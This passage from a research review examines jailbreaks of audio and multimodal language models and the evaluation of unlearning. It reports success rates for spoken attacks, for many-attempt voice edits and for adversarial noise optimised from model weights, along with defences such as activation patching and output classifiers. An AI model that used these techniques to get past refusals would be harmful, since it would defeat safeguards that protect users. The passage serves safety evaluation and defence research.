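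| Model | Audio input | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | undisclosed | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| DiVA | vectors | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | vectors | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni | vectors | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | vectors | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| VITA-1.0 | vectors | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | vectors | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | codes | 18.7 | 19.5 |
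| SpeechGPT | codes | 29.8 | 20.7 |
| SALMONN | vectors | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| SpiritLM | codes | 56.1 | 27.2 |

On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones, but LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the whole difference. Without them, the averages would be 18.2% for typed requests and 15.8% for spoken ones. On eight of the twelve models, the two rates were within about three percentage points of each other. Each request counts for 0.4 percentage points, so GPT-4o-Audio's rates amount to two harmful answers to typed requests and eight to spoken ones. Both hosted models are now several generations old.

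SpeechGPT and SpiritLM gave fewer harmful answers to speech, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the two models' poor performance with audio in general. A model can't fulfil a request it can't follow, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the models refused more.

The rates for typed requests aren't a perfect baseline either. Six of the models need some audio with every request, so the researchers added a second of silence to each typed one. Blank images change how often some vision-language models refuse, and silence might have a similar effect.

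Aloufi and colleagues also found that Phi-4-multimodal's replies were slightly more toxic when the prompts were spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's were slightly more toxic when they were typed.

Jailbreaks written for text gave less consistent results when read aloud. Across the 12 models, the success rate fell from 36.8% to 21.8% for one that sets the request inside layers of fiction, and from 33.2% to 22.8% for a stock template. But putting harmful examples before the request worked better in speech, raising the success rate from 15.6% to 42.3%. Persuasive rewordings succeeded about 90% of the time in both text and speech, with 40 attempts per request. Some jailbreaks also lost much of their effect when researchers turned them into pictures.

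### Why speech weakens refusal in some models

Freeze-Omni is good evidence that refusal learned from text can work for speech. Its developers kept the language model frozen and trained other components to feed speech into it, yet attacks succeeded only about three percentage points more often in speech than in text.

This can fail even in a model similar to DiVA. LLaMA-Omni has the same speech encoder and a closely related language model, but its rate rose by 49 points when the requests were spoken, compared with 2 for DiVA. The encoder is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models differ in their training and in how they connect speech to the language model (DiVA uses a 32-query Q-Former and LLaMA-Omni a linear projection), and this comparison can't separate the effects of those differences.

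Peng and colleagues plotted the last layer's activations in two dimensions for harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks. In LLaMA-Omni, the three types formed separate groups when typed but a single mixed group when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they stayed separate in both forms. This fits the explanation suggested by the image experiments, that a model refuses an input only if it produces activations similar to those that trigger refusal for text. However, such plots can distort distances, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations restored refusals.

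The paper recommends converting speech to discrete codes and training on a mix of speech and text, largely because GLM-4-Voice scored almost the same on spoken and typed attacks. The paper's results support this only weakly. Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous vectors, had an equally small gap, while typed attacks did better than spoken ones by 9 and 29 points on the other two models that use codes. GLM-4-Voice's result is also uncertain, because the paper gives the model's spoken rate elsewhere as 26.4%, which would make the gap nearly eight points.

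### Changing the voice, and trying again

Most of these tests use synthetic voices, but Peng and colleagues got similar results with human voices. Six people recorded all 246 requests, and the average success rate was 21.5%. Synthetic male and female voices, three other accents and three other speech synthesisers gave averages between 21.9% and 24.5%.

Individual models were less stable. A British accent cut the success rate on SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised it on SpiritLM from 27.2% to 39.8%. Testing only the default voice would have given a poor estimate of either model's success rate.

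Changing the language made a larger difference. The average success rate was lower in all nine other languages than in English, ranging from 6.5% in Russian to 18.9% in Chinese, perhaps because the models understood those languages less well. But Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese, so a model that refuses reliably in English may not refuse reliably in another language it understands.

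Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try many versions of a recording. Peng and colleagues made 18 edited versions of each recording, changing features such as pitch, speed, accent and background noise. The average success rate was 54.2%, apparently counting a request as successful if any version worked. With 600 versions, the average was 88.9%. Going from 18 to 600 versions raised the rate from 5.7% to 65.4% on GPT-4o-Audio and from 9.3% to 97.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

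These figures don't mean that a typical edited recording gets past refusal. If each attempt has an independent probability p of working, the chance that at least one of N attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^{N}$$

With p = 0.2% and N = 600, this is about 70%. GPT-4o-Audio could therefore have refused nearly every recording and still scored 65.4%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are easier than others, but the calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters.

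More recent models have the same weakness. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 100 harmful requests. Requests in plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time on average. Choosing the best of several changes to the sound, such as echo or a different pitch, raised this to 22.3%. Choosing the best of several ways of speaking, which varied in accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language, raised it to 45.8%. Some of those requests were also translated, so the 45.8% can't all be due to the voice. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which moderate emotion in the voice led to more successful attacks.

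These results don't show that speech is weaker than text when the attacker has many attempts, because they don't compare equal numbers of recordings and typed variants. The 40 persuasive rewordings succeeded 86.3% of the time when typed, which suggests that text would also do badly in such a comparison.

### Noise computed from the model's weights

An attacker with a model's weights can do much better than one who edits recordings at random. In *SPIRIT* (2025), Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues used the weights of Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni to compute faint noise that made the model more likely to agree to a harmful request without changing its words. The table gives the percentage of 246 harmful questions for which the attack succeeded.

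| Input | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text, given to the underlying language model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean speech | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech with random noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech with optimised noise | 79.5 | 91.7 |

The random-noise control suggests that the attack depends on the particular pattern of noise and not on poor sound quality. The attack also worked with all three synthetic voices, at rates between 76% and 82% on Qwen2-Audio.

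The 0% for LLaMA-Omni with clean speech is hard to reconcile with the 58.9% in *JALMBench*, but the two studies used different requests and defined success differently. *JALMBench* used a judge to decide whether the reply was harmful, whereas Djanibekov and colleagues looked for a reply that agreed to the request. They might not have counted a harmful answer that lacked such an agreement, so their 0% is weak evidence that LLaMA-Omni refuses clean speech. The results for Qwen2-Audio are closer, at 0% and 7.3%.

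Counting agreement could also exaggerate the effect of the noise, since both models sometimes answered and then added a refusal. But when Peng and colleagues judged replies to a similar attack by their content, the attack succeeded 82.9% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 88.2% on LLaMA-Omni, so the high rates don't depend on the scoring method.

Peng and colleagues' most prominent figure is an average success rate of 96.2% for an attack called AdvWave. In the version of AdvWave that produced this figure, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the request and a synthesiser reads the result aloud. The sound itself isn't optimised. The same rewordings weren't tested as typed text, so the figure can't show that speech made the attack more effective.

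### Defences against spoken attacks

Djanibekov and colleagues defend a model by repairing its activations while it runs, without retraining it. They first measure how strongly the attack noise affects each neuron. A neuron's sensitivity is the average size of the change that the noise causes in its activation:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|b_t - a_t\right|$$

where T is the number of positions in the input, a_t is the neuron's activation at position t of the clean recording and b_t is its activation at the same position of the noisy one. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.2 and 0.5 at two positions on the clean recording, and 1.2 and 0.1 on the noisy one. The differences are 1.0 and 0.4, so its sensitivity is 0.7.

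The researchers then choose the most sensitive neurons, for example the top 5%, and replace their activations with those from a clean version of the recording, which they call activation patching. They also tried setting the activations to zero or adding a constant, but patching gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

Patching worked best in the language model, where it stopped most attacks. With 5% of the neurons patched, Qwen2-Audio scored 6.80 out of 10 on a test of general audio questions, compared with 6.77 without a defence. Its word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.64% to 3.15%. Patching in the speech encoder lowered the score on general questions to about 6.4.

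In real use, the defender has no clean copy of an attacker's recording and has to estimate one with noise-reduction software. The researchers tested usefulness with such estimates but tested safety with activations from the actual clean recordings, so the safety results could be too optimistic. Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so its estimates might well be good enough, although it also lowered the score on general questions to 6.28. The attack recordings were also computed against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to compute noise that still works against it.

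Even so, restoring a small share of the activations through patching brings refusal back, which is evidence that the noise hadn't destroyed the model's ability to refuse and had only kept it from affecting the reply. The shift caused by an image has a similar effect in some vision-language models.

Simpler defences can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Without these defences, the ten models tested by Feng and colleagues refused 17.1% of harmless spoken requests. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt cut the success rate of the varied-voice attacks from 45.8% to 9.8%, but raised refusals of harmless requests to 46.1%. VoiceShield, a classifier that screens incoming audio, raised these refusals to 30.7% and lowered the attacks' success rate only to 44.1%.

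Another option, as with pictures, is to check the written reply. Peng and colleagues did this with Llama Guard, and the success rate for plain speech fell from 21.5% to 0.4%. The check was much less effective against AdvWave's reworded requests, which still succeeded 81.0% of the time.

### Scoring only the requests a model understood

A low attack success rate can mean that a model refused a spoken request or misheard it. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including text, speech, pictures, video and combinations of them, for a total of 23,328 test items. For each item, they also asked the model a harmless question about what it could see or hear. Five language models compared its answer with the original request, and people settled the close votes.

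Only items that the model described correctly count towards its safety. Let A be the share of these that received a harmful answer, and R the share that the model explicitly refused. The safety score is

$$S = \frac{(1-A)(1+0.5R)}{1.5}$$

Suppose a model understands 80 of 100 spoken requests, gives harmful answers to 20 of them and refuses 40. The ordinary attack success rate is 20%, but A is 25% and R is 50%, which gives a score of 0.625. A model that never gives harmful answers and never refuses scores 0.67, so a model can score fairly high with vague or evasive replies.

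Pan and colleagues also measure how much the score varies between forms:

$$C = e^{-5\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the safety scores. If a model scores 0.825 on typed requests and 0.625 on spoken ones, σ is 0.1 and C is about 0.61. If the two scores are equal, C is 1.

A consistent model can still be unsafe. Unified-IO2, an open model, had the highest consistency score of the eleven models tested (0.83) but the lowest average safety score (0.30), and was unsafe in nearly every form of request. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro's average safety score of 0.78 may be a mistake, because its reported rates of harmful answers and refusals imply a score closer to 0.7.

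Every model was less safe on average when a request combined sound and pictures than when it came in only one form. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were least safe when noisy speech was combined with typed text. Of the requests they understood in this form, Pro gave harmful answers to 16.8% and Flash to 50.8%.

Excluding misunderstood requests improves the comparison, but the speech and text scores can then cover different sets of requests, because a model may understand some requests in only one form. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in both forms would be fairer.

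### Refusal training on text, tested with speech

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether refusal training carries over to speech. They trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and audio, on four safety datasets. Two contained only text, two contained images with text, and none contained speech. The table gives the percentage of understood requests that received a harmful answer. In the spoken form, the harmful phrase was spoken and the instruction was typed.

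| Training data | Typed | Spoken phrase, typed instruction | Picture of words, typed instruction | Picture and speech, typed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 36.5 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 16.9 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |

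Training on text reduced harmful answers to speech. With HH-Harmless, the rate fell by 63% of its starting value for typed requests, 46% for spoken ones and 35% for pictures of words. PKU-SafeRLHF reduced it less, again most for typed requests and least for pictures of words. But after training on either dataset, the model was still nearly five times as likely to answer harmfully when the harmful phrase was spoken.

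Some of that gap may come from splitting the request between speech and typed text, as FigStep does with pictures and text. A recording of the complete request would be a better test of speech alone. The experiment also covers only one model, which was already poor at refusing spoken requests.

Surprisingly, training on images and text protected the model against harmful spoken requests better than training on text alone. The model may have learned to respond to harmful content outside the typed words, whatever its form. But the datasets also differ in their requests and answers, so the images may not be the cause. Accuracy on a general test fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, but that test doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and VLGuard is known to increase such refusals in vision-language models.

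Pan and colleagues added speech to the training data by converting HH-Harmless and VLGuard into the forms used in the test. The resulting models were only slightly safer than those trained on the original data, and the gains were smallest for requests that combined pictures and speech.

### Unlearning private facts from spoken questions

The main study of unlearning with spoken questions is by Liu, who trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on facts about roughly 800 invented people. The training set had 1,000 spoken questions about private details, such as phone numbers and salaries, and 1,000 about harmless ones, such as hobbies. The test used the same questions in voices that weren't in the training data. After 40 passes through the data, the model revealed 49.4% of the private facts and correctly answered 65.3% of the harmless questions.

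Liu then tried four unlearning methods. Three of them, gradient ascent, refusal tuning and DPO with refusals, are also common for text. The fourth, task arithmetic, trains a separate copy of the original model on the private facts alone and records how its weights change. It then subtracts a fraction λ of that change, τ, from the weights of the model that has to forget:

$$\theta_{unlearned} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

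The table compares the methods at settings that left similar amounts of private information, with all figures in per cent.

| Method | Private facts revealed | Harmless facts correct | General audio questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| DPO with refusals | 8.6 | 53.7 | 63.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 8.5 | 50.4 | 61.5 |
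| Refusal tuning | 7.9 | 43.7 | 63.7 |
| Retrained without the private facts | 0.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 |

Gradient ascent cut leaks by 80% and lowered accuracy on harmless facts by only three points. Ten more passes reduced leaks to 1.0% but left only 37.0% of the harmless answers correct. Task arithmetic reduced leaks to 1.2% but left only 27.7% of those answers correct. This loss isn't inevitable, since the retrained model revealed almost nothing private and did better than the original on harmless facts.

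The damage was mostly limited to questions about the invented people. Scores on general audio questions barely changed, so a developer who checked only general audio ability would have missed the problem. Refusal tuning taught the model to decline harmless questions about these people as well as private ones. When Liu gave both kinds of question to a text version of Qwen, they produced overlapping activations, which may help explain why the methods had trouble separating them.

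The model declined private questions after refusal tuning or DPO. After gradient ascent or task arithmetic, it tended to give wrong or invented details, which the leak rate also counts as success.

Unfamiliar voices make this a better test than replaying the training recordings, but the questions were worded the same way in training and testing. The results therefore show that forgetting didn't depend on a particular voice, but they don't show whether it would hold if the questions were reworded. They also don't cover unlearning a speaker's voice, which can itself be private information. Sarwar and colleagues list voice biometrics among the unresolved problems for unlearning with audio.

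Liu used speech for both unlearning and testing, so the study can't show whether text unlearning carries over to speech. Hsu and colleagues taught the same Qwen model facts through typed questions, but it could answer few spoken questions about them. If unlearning from typed questions transfers to speech as poorly, the model could still reveal a fact when someone asks for it aloud. However, Hsu and colleagues recovered many of the missing answers by correcting the model's activations, so typed and spoken questions may share some stored knowledge that text unlearning could weaken for both.

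Liu wrote the questions as text before converting them to speech, so a direct test would need little new data. Researchers could use the typed questions to make the model unlearn the private facts, then ask the same questions aloud. The test would include only questions that the model answered in both forms before unlearning.

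## How a test can report forgetting that did not happen

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make Qwen3-VL-8B unlearn facts about real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with photographs fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. On questions that gave the name in text, it fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. A tester who used only photographs would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

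Testing in only one input form can give a misleading result. A score can also be low because the model couldn't read the picture, never knew the fact, or had already seen the test images during unlearning, or because the judge made mistakes.

### Requests the model could not read or hear

A model can't answer a harmful request that it can't read, so it looks safe. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this effect with 6-pixel text and with larger text in degraded images. Combining blur, noise and low contrast cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 3.2%, although the model and the requests were the same.

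*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers made small changes to pictures of text to move their vectors closer to those of the typed words. The changes made the words easier for the models to read and reduced refusals. The balance between these effects depended on the model's safety filter and how degraded the picture was.

The same mistake can happen with speech when other failures are taken for refusals. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), an attack on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded 98.8% of the time as text and 80.3% of the time in a neutral voice. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the others, the model stopped too early, repeated itself or did both. If those proportions hold for the neutral voice, the model refused fewer than 3% of the attempts in that voice.

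Harmless requests in the same form can show whether models understand that form less well. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine audio-language models on harmful spoken requests that mixed two languages, and on harmless ones built the same way. Mixing languages reduced the share of harmless requests that the models fulfilled from 70.9% to 55.7%, and raised the share of off-topic replies from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models evidently understood less, yet the attack success rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%.

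Dividing each attack success rate by the share of harmless requests fulfilled roughly corrects for poor comprehension. The corrected rates are 23% for one language and 38% for two, which suggests that poor comprehension hid most of the increase. The correction is rough because the models may have understood some of the harmless requests and refused them anyway.

Aloufi and colleagues, like Omni-SafetyBench, score only the requests that a model understood. Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2-Audio refused about half of these and gave unsafe answers to about 10% and 11% respectively. They neither refused nor answered unsafely on the remaining 40% or so, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that a model refused the rest, even among requests it understood.

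### Facts the model never learned

Unlearning can't remove a fact that the model didn't know. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) check for this in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* by training one model on all the data and a reference model on only the data to be kept. They proceed only if the first model scores at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference model on the forget set.

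MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of invented people, failed this check. The model trained on everything answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly, and the reference answered 6.2%. Matching the reference would lower accuracy by only 12.7 points, and the standard error of such a difference is 4 to 5 points, so methods could differ considerably in quality without a detectable difference in their scores.

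The problem came partly from the training rather than the profiles. When the researchers trained the model for longer, at a higher learning rate and on fewer people, it named the right person 62.2% of the time, while the reference model never did. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to every result on MLLMU-Bench, but anyone using the benchmark needs to report the model's score before unlearning.

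Coding mistakes can have the same effect. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, correct training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on other questions. Training for a single pass reduced this gap to 2 points, and computing the loss on the question and image as well as the answer eliminated it. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* that LLaVA-1.5 learned only weakly from MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench, two benchmarks with invented faces. Even after training on the invented people, the model gave their names much lower probabilities than the names of 20 public figures it had already learned.

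The researchers point to two causes. The benchmarks have too few questions about each person, and nearly all of them identify the person only by photograph. In experiments with one invented person, accuracy rose as the researchers added questions, and it was highest when 70% of the questions also gave the person's name. This fits the earlier evidence that a model has to learn to link a face to a name before it can use the name to recall anything else.

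The ReMem benchmark has 20 invented people, with 100 questions about each. After training on it, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 gave 91.5% of the personal details correctly, and 81.3% when the pictures and question wording were new.

Real facts need the same check, separately for each input form. Chew and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write out answers before unlearning and scored their overlap with the reference answers out of 100. The model scored 70.5 on text questions but only 15.8 on photograph questions, so a score near zero on those photograph questions after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning caused forgetting.

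### Tests that reuse the training images

Many benchmarks test forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning, so a model can pass by rejecting those particular pictures.

Chew and colleagues built a benchmark called GEMMU to prevent this. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For each one, the researchers used five images for training and ten others for testing, and reworded the questions. They split the retain set the same way, because a model can memorise the examples it should keep as easily as those it should forget.

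They found that testing on the training examples could make unlearning look better in both respects. Accuracy on the forget set was lower on the training images than on new ones, while accuracy on the retain set was higher. The difference was larger when the questions used images than when they used names. They attribute this to images varying more than names. Tokyo Tower, for example, looks different depending on the angle and light, but its written name hardly changes.

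ReMem reports a similar comparison. After gradient ascent, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 was asked questions that included both the name and a picture. It still gave 27.1% of the details it was meant to forget when tested on the training examples, and 35.7% when tested on new ones. Both model sizes scored higher on the new examples after each of the five unlearning methods, even though those examples had been harder before unlearning.

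These results are uncertain. The spacing of the scores on new examples suggests there were only 56 questions, so the 8.6-point gap is about five answers. On questions that identified the person only by photograph, the new examples gave the higher score in just six of ten cases. The new examples changed both the wording and the picture, so either could explain the difference.

Reordering the answer options can bring back answers that a model seemed to have forgotten. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on science questions with the options in several orders, then made it unlearn some of the questions. Of the unlearned questions that the model got wrong in the original order, it got 25% right in every other order tested, compared with 6% for a model that had never trained on those questions. On a second benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%, so this recovery doesn't always occur. *Position*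 (2026) recommends testing with harder variations, including reworded questions about images and questions in text alone.

Duplicate questions cause the opposite error. MMBench, a general test of vision-language models, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with its options rearranged. A random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the model trains on the answers it should be forgetting.

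### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge added later

GEMMU mainly uses facts that models learned in their original training. To test whether this matters, Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks that they had taught the models through fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. This held for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. Averaged over eight methods, the pattern was the same but the difference was smaller. These results support PPU-Bench's earlier warning about relying on invented people.

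The researchers also give a mathematical argument about the cost of forgetting. Let θ₀ be the weights from the original training and γ the amount by which the score on the target has to fall. C is the cost, meaning the fall in the model's score on other subjects. For facts added by fine-tuning, a solution with no cost always exists, because returning to θ₀ removes the facts and leaves the other knowledge as it was. For facts from the original training, they derive a minimum cost:

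$$C \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\mu d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d, \qquad d = \gamma / K$$

K is the fastest rate at which the target score can change as the weights move, so the weights must move at least a distance d. Moving them might improve other knowledge, but at a rate of at most ε₀. The proof also assumes a penalty on other knowledge that grows with the square of the distance, with strength μ. It requires this penalty to exceed the possible improvement at distance d, so there is always a net loss of other knowledge.

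Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 2, K is 1, μ is 0.5 and ε₀ is 0.1. The weights must move at least 2 units. At that distance, the penalty is 0.5 × 2² / 2 = 1.0 and the improvement is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so other knowledge must lose at least 0.8. If γ doubles to 4, the minimum loss rises to 3.6.

The proof assumes a penalty under which moving the weights in any direction harms other knowledge, which is close to what the proposition is meant to prove. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that their result depends on it. The zero-penalty solution also has limited practical use, since a developer who still has the original weights can restore them without an unlearning method.

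The benchmark's own results don't fit the proposition well. Gradient difference, which also trains the model on the retain set, cut LLaVA-1.5's average score on the targets from 60.6 to 1.7 but raised its average score on retained subjects from 56.8 to 62.6. This doesn't refute the proof, which uses a different kind of score and covers only small changes to the weights. More likely, the model learned retained facts it hadn't known, and any damage was to knowledge in neither set. But the result shows that a good score on the retain set is weak evidence that unlearning did no harm.

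### Settings chosen for each method

Unlearning methods need different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, but most benchmarks use the same settings for every method. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's answers on the retain set close to the original ones. RMU performed clearly better at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min performed far better at 0.00005.

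Refusal tuning was also sensitive to the learning rate. On photographs of fruit, it had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B at the three lower learning rates but worked at the highest. A researcher who tried only the lower rates would have concluded that the method fails.

GEMMU therefore tunes each method separately. It picks the settings with the largest difference between the average retain score and the average forget score, using only the training examples so that the test can't influence the choice. The best two of the nine methods, gradient difference and SCRUB, were fairly old and simple. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match the copy on the retain set. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, but in GEMMU it finished fifth on one model and sixth on the other.

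Under this ranking, a higher retain score is always better, even when the increase comes from newly learned facts. The ranking also treats the lowest possible forget score as ideal, which Khan and colleagues dispute. In their experiments, models that had never trained on the forget questions still answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, because they could work out many of the answers from other knowledge. A model that scores 20% on such questions has therefore lost knowledge beyond what it learned from the training examples.

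Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models with six methods and three learning rates. In 64 of them, accuracy on retained questions fell below 70%. On LLaVA-1.5 at the lowest rate, methods with lower forget-set scores also tended to score closer to the reference model. At the highest rate, this relationship reversed completely on MMBench, and the method that seemed to forget most scored furthest from the reference model.

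### Failing on photographs but not on names

The RMU result at the start of this section comes from GEMMU's comparison of photograph and text questions. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, on new test examples.

| Method | Targets, photographs | Targets, text | Retained, photographs | Retained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
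| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| Gradient difference | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| Refusal tuning | 65.2 | 86.4 | 53.8 | 90.4 |
| MANU | 49.7 | 35.6 | 76.3 | 65.1 |

RMU's gap apparently arose even though the model was trained to forget using both photograph and text questions, so unlearning only from photographs probably doesn't explain it. Chew and colleagues don't name the forget data where they report the result, but their definition of the forget set and their training examples include both kinds of question.

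The researchers conclude that a method removed the whole concept if accuracy falls on both photographs and text, and that it cut the link between a subject's appearance and the facts about it if accuracy falls only on photographs. On this interpretation, a model treated with RMU still knows the facts about a subject but no longer recognises it in a photograph.

The score of 2.5% suggests suppression rather than forgetting. The benchmark's example questions have four options, so a model that had stopped recognising the subject and guessed would get about 25% right. To score much lower, it has to avoid the correct option or fail to give a usable answer. Its accuracy on photographs of retained subjects barely changed, so it must still be able to distinguish them from the forgotten ones. RMU may have taught the model to detect the forgotten subjects and fail to answer correctly when shown them.

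It is unclear why RMU affected only photographs. The reason may be that a photograph fills many more positions in the input than a short question does, so training that pushes the activations at all these positions towards a random direction acts mostly on the image vectors. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The researchers' labels also fit their results fairly loosely, so the scores in each form are more informative. They say SCRUB cuts only the link to appearance, but it also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's combined score on text questions by 58.5%. They classify NPO as removing whole concepts, although on LLaVA-1.5 it lowered the combined scores by only 16.4% for photographs and 34.2% for text.

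### Judges that misread replies

Tests of harmful behaviour usually depend on an automatic judge. Balaji and colleagues checked theirs against the majority view of three people, who all labelled the same 175 replies without knowing which model had produced them or whether it had undergone unlearning. Agreement on whether a reply was safe or unsafe was substantial, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

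A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flagged that people also considered unsafe, and its recall is the share of all unsafe replies that it flagged. The search for refusal phrases had a precision of 69% and a recall of 72%. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 90% but a recall of only 51%. It missed 74% of the unsafe replies given after unlearning, which the researchers attribute to answers that complied only partly or subtly.

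These errors can change a reported attack success rate considerably. If p is the true share of unsafe replies, R the judge's recall and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$$r = Rp + f(1-p)$$

The published figures imply that f is about 3% for Llama Guard and 17% for the phrase search. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are unsafe before unlearning and 20 afterwards. Llama Guard's recall is 51% before unlearning and 26% after, and the phrase search's error rates do not change.

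| | Truly unsafe | Reported by Llama Guard | Reported by phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60 | 32 | 50 |
| After unlearning | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Unlearning did help, and both judges show an improvement. But Llama Guard flags fewer than half of the remaining unsafe replies, while the phrase search flags too many. The phrase search might overcount even more after unlearning, because it also counts broken replies and unusual refusals as successful attacks.

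A test can report zero unsafe replies when the model gave several, because the classifier that grades the replies can miss them. If Llama Guard has a 74% chance of missing each unsafe reply, independently of the others, it has about a 41% chance of missing all of three unsafe replies and a 5% chance of missing all of ten. Balaji and colleagues used 72 typed questions in one of their tests, so a model that gave ten unsafe replies, a true rate of 14%, could occasionally score zero.

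The error rates are uncertain. The published figures together imply that about a third of the checked replies were unsafe, but the paper's appendix counts 83 unsafe replies out of 175, or nearly half. The rates may also differ between sets of questions. After LLaVA-1.5 unlearned from images, Llama Guard flagged ten of its replies to the typed questions. Dividing ten by 26% suggests 38 unsafe replies, but only 29 replies lacked a refusal phrase. The human check is good evidence that Llama Guard misses many unsafe replies after unlearning, but it doesn't provide a correction that works for every set of questions.

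Twelve of the 175 replies fell into a borderline category. The paper describes them as refusals that leaked some harmful information, but its appendix says a reply went into this category when all three people disagreed. Some may therefore have been unclear rather than partly harmful. The estimated benefit of unlearning stayed at about 36 percentage points whether the researchers counted these replies as safe, counted them as unsafe or left them out.

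Scoring factual answers can go wrong even when each question has one correct option. Khan and colleagues tested a lenient rule that accepts a reply if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the correct letters and 84% for wrong ones, so the rule barely distinguished between them. The same rule reduced the gap between a model that had learned the forget set and one that hadn't from 18 points to 4. Testers can easily check for this problem by scoring a known wrong answer with the same rule.

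Scores based on word overlap have a similar weakness, because biographies share many phrases and a model can get part of the score without knowing whom it is describing. For the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, a model that had memorised the biographies scored 45.2% on word overlap, and one that had never seen them scored 27.6%. When Khan and colleagues counted only whether the reply named the right person, the scores were 62.2% and zero.

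A test can also suggest that knowledge remains when it may not. Kwon and colleagues rank the true answer among all the values in the dataset by the likelihood the model assigns to each, scoring first place as 100 and last as 0. After NPO, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 averaged 52.2 on questions that gave the name. They warn that the method may only have masked the facts, but ranking the values at random would average 50. A score near zero would be stronger evidence of remaining knowledge, because a model that consistently ranks the true answer last must still have information about it.

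## What tests would support a claim of removal

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the model's score on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model got 63.3% right, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But it refused or sidestepped some of the questions, and if those count as correct, the score is 90.0%.

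The higher figure is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI calculates it because refusal can make a capable model look as if it lacks the knowledge. Anyone who claims to have removed a capability has to rule this out for every input form the model accepts.

### Claims of increasing strength

Developers can make several claims about a safety change, and each needs more evidence than the one above it in the table.

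| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves untested |
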